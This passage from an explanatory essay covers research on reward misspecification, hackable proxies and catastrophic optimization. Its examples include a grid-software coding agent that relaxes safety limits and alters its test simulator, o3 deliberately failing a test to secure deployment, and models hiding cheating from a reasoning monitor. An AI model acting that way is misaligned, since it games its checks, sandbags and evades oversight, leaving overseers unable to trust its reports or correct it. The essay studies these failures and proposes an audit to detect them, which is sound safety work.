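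The final loss in this example is under 2 points. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add two conditions under which losses have no limit. Pushing any attribute far enough must make the world either impossible or arbitrarily bad, and at least one attribute missing from the objective must be able to fall very low. Suppose that two attributes x and y can add up to at most zero, and that utility is −exp(−x) − exp(−y), so each further drop in an attribute does more harm than the last. With both at zero, utility is −2. If a robot rewarded only for x shifts 5 units from y to x, utility falls to about −148, and the robot's reward keeps rising if it shifts more. The harm from an omission therefore depends on what the designers left out and how far it can fall.

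They also prove that some remedies work. If the robot must leave the missing attributes as they are, any gain in its score can be a gain in true utility. Alternatively, the person can keep revising the objective to cover whatever currently matters most. In the table, that would mean changing the objective when all four attributes reach 5. This second remedy works only if the robot wastes no resources, changes the world slowly enough for the person to react, and does not interfere with the revisions. Such interference falls under the fourth link of the risk argument, which concerns acting against oversight.

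### How rarely a proxy is safe to optimize

A designer might hope for a proxy whose omissions are harmless. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe et al., 2022) calls a proxy and a true reward hackable if some change of policy raises the expected proxy reward but lowers the expected true reward, and unhackable otherwise.

In their example, a robot can clean any of three rooms, an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning just the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, even though the owner would prefer the other two clean. A proxy that gives 1 point each for the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, as long as the robot doesn't choose at random whether to clean a room.

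That changes if the robot can choose some actions at random. Suppose it always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic half the time. On average it earns 0.5 points on the proxy and 1.5 from the owner. If it always cleans only the attic, it earns 1 point on each. The attic-only policy scores higher on the proxy, even though it is worse for the owner.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this is the general rule. If the agent can choose among all policies, including random ones, the only unhackable proxies are those that rank every policy as the true reward does and those that rank all policies equally. The argument is simplest for an agent that can toss a coin at the start and then stick to the policy it picks. If a proxy is unhackable and neither it nor the true reward is constant, one policy is best on both and another is worst on both. Each reward can then be rescaled so that the worst policy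 scores 0 and the best scores 1. If a third policy scored 0.3 on the true reward and 0.7 on the proxy, a fair coin toss between the best and worst policies would score 0.5 on both. Switching from the coin toss to the third policy would raise the proxy and lower the true reward, so the proxy would be hackable. An unhackable proxy must therefore give every policy the same score as the true reward on these scales.

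The theorem still applies when we consider only policies that come close to the highest proxy reward. If we consider only a finite list of policies, however, a useful unhackable proxy exists, subject to a condition that *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects. The original condition allowed lists of just two policies, but a proxy can only rank two policies correctly, reverse them or tie them, which leaves no room for a useful simplification.

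These results are weaker than they sound. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict" because it counts a pair as hackable even if training would never find any of the misranked policies. Their example is an agent that learns to wash dishes and could in principle solve climate change, but would earn no proxy reward for doing so. A hackable proxy may also never be hacked, and a hack need not be serious. Skalse and colleagues note that others had argued that even slight errors in a reward could be catastrophic if agents seek power, but that nobody had rigorously established this.

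### Why competence could be the danger

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) sets out conditions under which a misspecified objective leads to catastrophe. It calls an objective consequentialist if it scores only outcomes, regardless of how the agent brought them about. Other objectives score the actions themselves, as when a model learns to imitate what people do. An objective is fixed if the designer settles it before the agent learns about its environment. Consequentialist objectives are attractive because a designer can reward a cure for cancer without knowing how to find one. This also makes them risky, because the designer has not examined most of the ways to earn the reward.

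In their model, each outcome has a true reward r* between −1 and 1, and the agent has a proxy r̂ built from information that the designer supplies. The agent knows exactly how its environment works and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. Marklund and colleagues compare it with two cases:

- **An uninformed policy** contains no information about the environment or the designer's preferences. A humanoid robot with an untrained network would fall over and lie there, which is useless but benign. V₀ is the best expected true reward from such a policy.
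- **An uninformed objective** contains no information about preferences either, but a supremely capable agent optimizes it. A robot that is rewarded for arbitrary patterns in its camera images might rearrange the world to produce them. V̄ is the best expected true reward in this case, and σ̄ is the standard deviation of that reward.

They expect V̄ to be close to zero and V₀ to be much higher, and they place a safety threshold V† between the two. Their theorem states that the agent can stay above the threshold only if

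I(r*; r̂) ≥ (1/p) · D(V† ‖ V̄ + σ̄/2)

The left side is the number of bits of information that the proxy contains about the true reward, which can't exceed what the designer supplied. On the right, p measures attainability. It is the chance that a capable agent could bring about a particular outcome if it tried, averaged over the environments it might face, for whichever outcome makes that chance highest. D is the KL divergence between two biased coins:

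D(a ‖ b) = a log₂(a/b) + (1 − a) log₂[(1 − a)/(1 − b)]

It grows without limit as b approaches zero, so the designer has to supply more information the worse an arbitrary objective would turn out.

A simplified case, in which every outcome is either safe or unsafe, shows where the two factors come from. Suppose that 1 outcome in 1,000 is safe and the designer wants a safe result at least half the time. The proof for this case doesn't need the σ̄/2 term, so D compares 0.5 with 0.001 and is about 4 bits. Suppose also that only 1 outcome in a billion is attainable, and the designer can't know in advance which ones are. The agent in effect goes down the proxy's ranking until it reaches an outcome it can bring about, which takes about a billion steps on average. The top billion places must therefore be reasonably safe, so the designer has to supply at least 4 billion bits.

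Random behaviour is safe in this model because most policies achieve very little. If 99% of policies lead to safe outcomes but only 0.1% of outcomes are safe, an agent that picks a policy at random is safe 99% of the time, while one that perfectly optimizes an arbitrary objective is safe 0.1% of the time. This gap between policies and outcomes is an assumption of the model. It is plausible for a robot that has to learn to walk before it can do any damage, but less so for an agent with administrator access to a database, where one careless command can delete everything.

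Marklund and colleagues illustrate the danger with a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its reward depends on the number of outages and on whether the code passes periodic simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit. The agent relaxes the limits to reduce the number of outages, then modifies the simulator so that the code still passes. The relaxed limits put the grid at risk of a catastrophic blackout. An incompetent agent could not have got this change accepted. The designers could forbid this trick once they knew about it, but the theorem concerns all the tricks they have not thought of.

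In the same model, moderate optimization helps. No matter how little information the designer supplies, some proxy, optimized to the right level, beats the uninformed policy, provided that some of the best uninformed policies turn out better than others. Marklund and colleagues call this "Goldilocks' Law". The pattern resembles the overoptimization curves for reward models, and Aouad and colleagues derived their scaling law from a similar model.

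### How much information is too much?

The argument works only if the theorem's lower bound is impractically high. Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing one outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes, and that a sufficient contingency plan might list millions or billions of outcomes. But that estimate is for describing every detail of an outcome. Picking out some safe outcome takes much less information if safe outcomes are not extremely rare. The 4 billion bits in the example above come to 500 megabytes, which is a lot of information about human preferences but not an unattainable amount. The bound would be prohibitive only if safe outcomes were almost unimaginably rare.

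The theorem also assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one outcome is bad gives no information about a nearly identical one. Real reward models do generalize, though imperfectly. Marklund and colleagues address this by grouping outcomes that share the same reward, and argue that the bound stays high because similar outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable together.

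That last step matters a great deal. Suppose a group contains 10 billion outcomes, each attainable with a chance of 1 in a billion. If the chances are independent, the agent can almost certainly reach at least one outcome in the group, so a single safe group is enough for a plan. If all 10 billion are attainable or unattainable together, the chance is still 1 in a billion and grouping doesn't help. For broad groups such as "the grid keeps running within its limits", a skilled agent could presumably find some way to succeed in most environments. The theorem is best read as a proof that competence can turn an error in the objective into a catastrophe, but it doesn't establish how large the error must be in practice.

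### Catastrophic and merely poor performance

Researchers usually compare an agent with the best possible one, and by that standard a slightly inefficient agent and a ruinous one both fall short. A companion paper, *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026), proposes two other points of comparison. The baseline value V∅ is what people would get if nobody deployed the agent. The orthogonal value V⊥ is what they would get if the state of the world had nothing to do with their preferences. Performance V is catastrophic to degree η, a number from 0 to 1, if

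V ≤ ηV⊥ + (1 − η)V∅

At η = 1, the agent has destroyed everything that made the world better for people than an arbitrary world. A robot that knocks over a vase also leaves the world below the baseline, but only by a tiny η.

In a small gridworld where a person has already moved things toward a preferred location, Marklund and colleagues calculate a baseline of about 7.8, of which 4.1 comes from past improvements and 3.7 from future ones. The orthogonal value is 0, so an agent that achieved 3.9 would be catastrophic to degree 0.5. They also give a more intuitive example from Minecraft, a game in which players build with blocks. If a player has built a city, a world of randomly chosen blocks would contain none of it. A malicious agent could do worse by building something the player hates. The orthogonal value doesn't include this possibility because the usual worry about misaligned AI is indifference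 rather than malice.

This definition replaces one based on what a supremely capable agent would do with an unrelated objective, which is close to the V̄ in the theorem. Marklund and colleagues now consider the earlier definition problematic because it assumes something about what such an agent would achieve.

Most hacks described so far would count for very little on this scale. A model that looks up a published fix may even leave its user better off than having no model. But the scale uses averages, so a 1% chance of losing everything counts the same as a certain loss of 1%. Someone worried about permanent catastrophe would want to distinguish the two. The definition also doesn't require irreversibility, the fifth link of the risk argument, although repairable damage will usually lower the total less.

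### Do present agents meet the conditions?

Marklund and colleagues state in their abstract that the results apply to any objective that modern AI development produces, but their conclusion is more cautious. They write there that developers typically stop training early and deploy a model with fixed parameters, which does not explicitly optimize a consequentialist objective. The model might still behave as if it did, and they leave it to future work to establish when that is dangerous.

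The description fits better during training. If a coding agent earns reward whenever the tests pass, its objective depends little on how it passed them. But developers keep revising their graders, so the objective stays fixed for weeks or months rather than permanently. Some developers also score actions, by withholding reward when a second model judges that the agent cheated.

The best evidence that an objective persists after training is the o3 experiment, in which the model's honesty depended on what it believed its grader rewarded. This suggests a single aim behind many kinds of behaviour. It also shows that the aim is less fixed than the theorem requires, because researchers changed the behaviour just by changing what the model believed about the grader.

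Agents also show little sign of caring about what happens after their task ends. One possible exception is that the released o3 sometimes failed an arithmetic test on purpose when a high score would have prevented its deployment, though this was rare and has other possible explanations. The theorem doesn't require long-term concern, since the outcomes it covers can fall within one working session, and an agent could do permanent damage in that time. But concern for later outcomes would give an agent a reason to resist correction, and developers would have more chances to step in if agents lacked that concern.

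Capability is harder to judge. The theorem applies to an agent that knows its environment completely and chooses its policy perfectly, which no system does. It doesn't establish how far short of that ideal an agent must fall to be safe. The Hugging Face incident shows that agents can seriously damage outside systems long before they reach it. But those agents were skilled and also made a basic mistake about how they would be scored, whereas the theorem deals only with skill.

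### Objections to the wider argument

Some critics think researchers are too quick to attribute goals to models. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield et al., 2025) compares research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. The ape researchers relied too much on striking anecdotes and had no firm theory of what they were testing. The criticism applies to any single transcript in which a model appears to plan a deception, because one transcript doesn't show how often the model does this or whether the plan guided its actions. It applies less to experiments that change one belief and compare hundreds of attempts. It applies most to claims about models' long-term aims, where the risk argument most needs evidence, because those claims still rest on a few staged scenarios.

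Belrose and Pope criticize a different step in *Counting Arguments Provide No Evidence for AI Doom* (2024). One argument for expecting bad goals is that far more bad goals than good ones are compatible with success in training. Belrose and Pope reply that the same reasoning would imply that neural networks nearly always fail on new data, because far more functions fit only the training data than fit both the training data and new data. In practice, trained networks often generalize well.

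The theorem about catastrophe does not count goals, but it is open to a similar reply because it assumes independent rewards. If a reward model can generalize from outcomes people have judged to those they have not, the designer needs to supply much less information. Goal misgeneralization makes this less reassuring. The CoinRun agent's skills transferred very well to new levels, but it still ran past the coin. Good generalization on average doesn't guarantee the intended result where a proxy and the intended objective differ.

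Another objection is that reward hacking is an ordinary engineering fault that is easy to notice. Customers want code that works, so a company whose agents fake their results has a commercial reason to fix the problem. There is evidence for this view. Simple precautions removed most exploits in Thaman's benchmark, and OpenAI's newest models have the lowest cheating rates in Gray Swan's tests. Skalse and colleagues observed in 2022 that developers had usually been able to avoid reward hacking by taking some care. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that most published examples are benign and that designers can typically repair the objective.

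But commercial pressure corrects only the faults that somebody notices. Rogero cites a Qwen Team finding that reward hacking becomes more common as coding agents become too capable for the tools that check their work. Penalizing suspicious activity during training reduced the problem without eliminating it. Fixes can also teach a model to hide its intentions, as when it learns to leave them out of reasoning that a monitor penalizes. And harm can rise even as the rate of cheating falls. If a new model cheats a tenth as often but controls systems where a typical hack does a hundred times the damage, expected harm goes up tenfold.

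A developer could test the engineering view against the concealment view by measuring cheating with both the monitor used in training and a separate audit that never influences training. If repairs remove the tendency to cheat, both measured rates should fall, but if they teach the model to hide its cheating, only the monitor's rate should fall. The audit would have to examine the agent's actions rather than just its reasoning, because a model that has learned to hide its cheating from one reader of its reasoning may hide it from others too.
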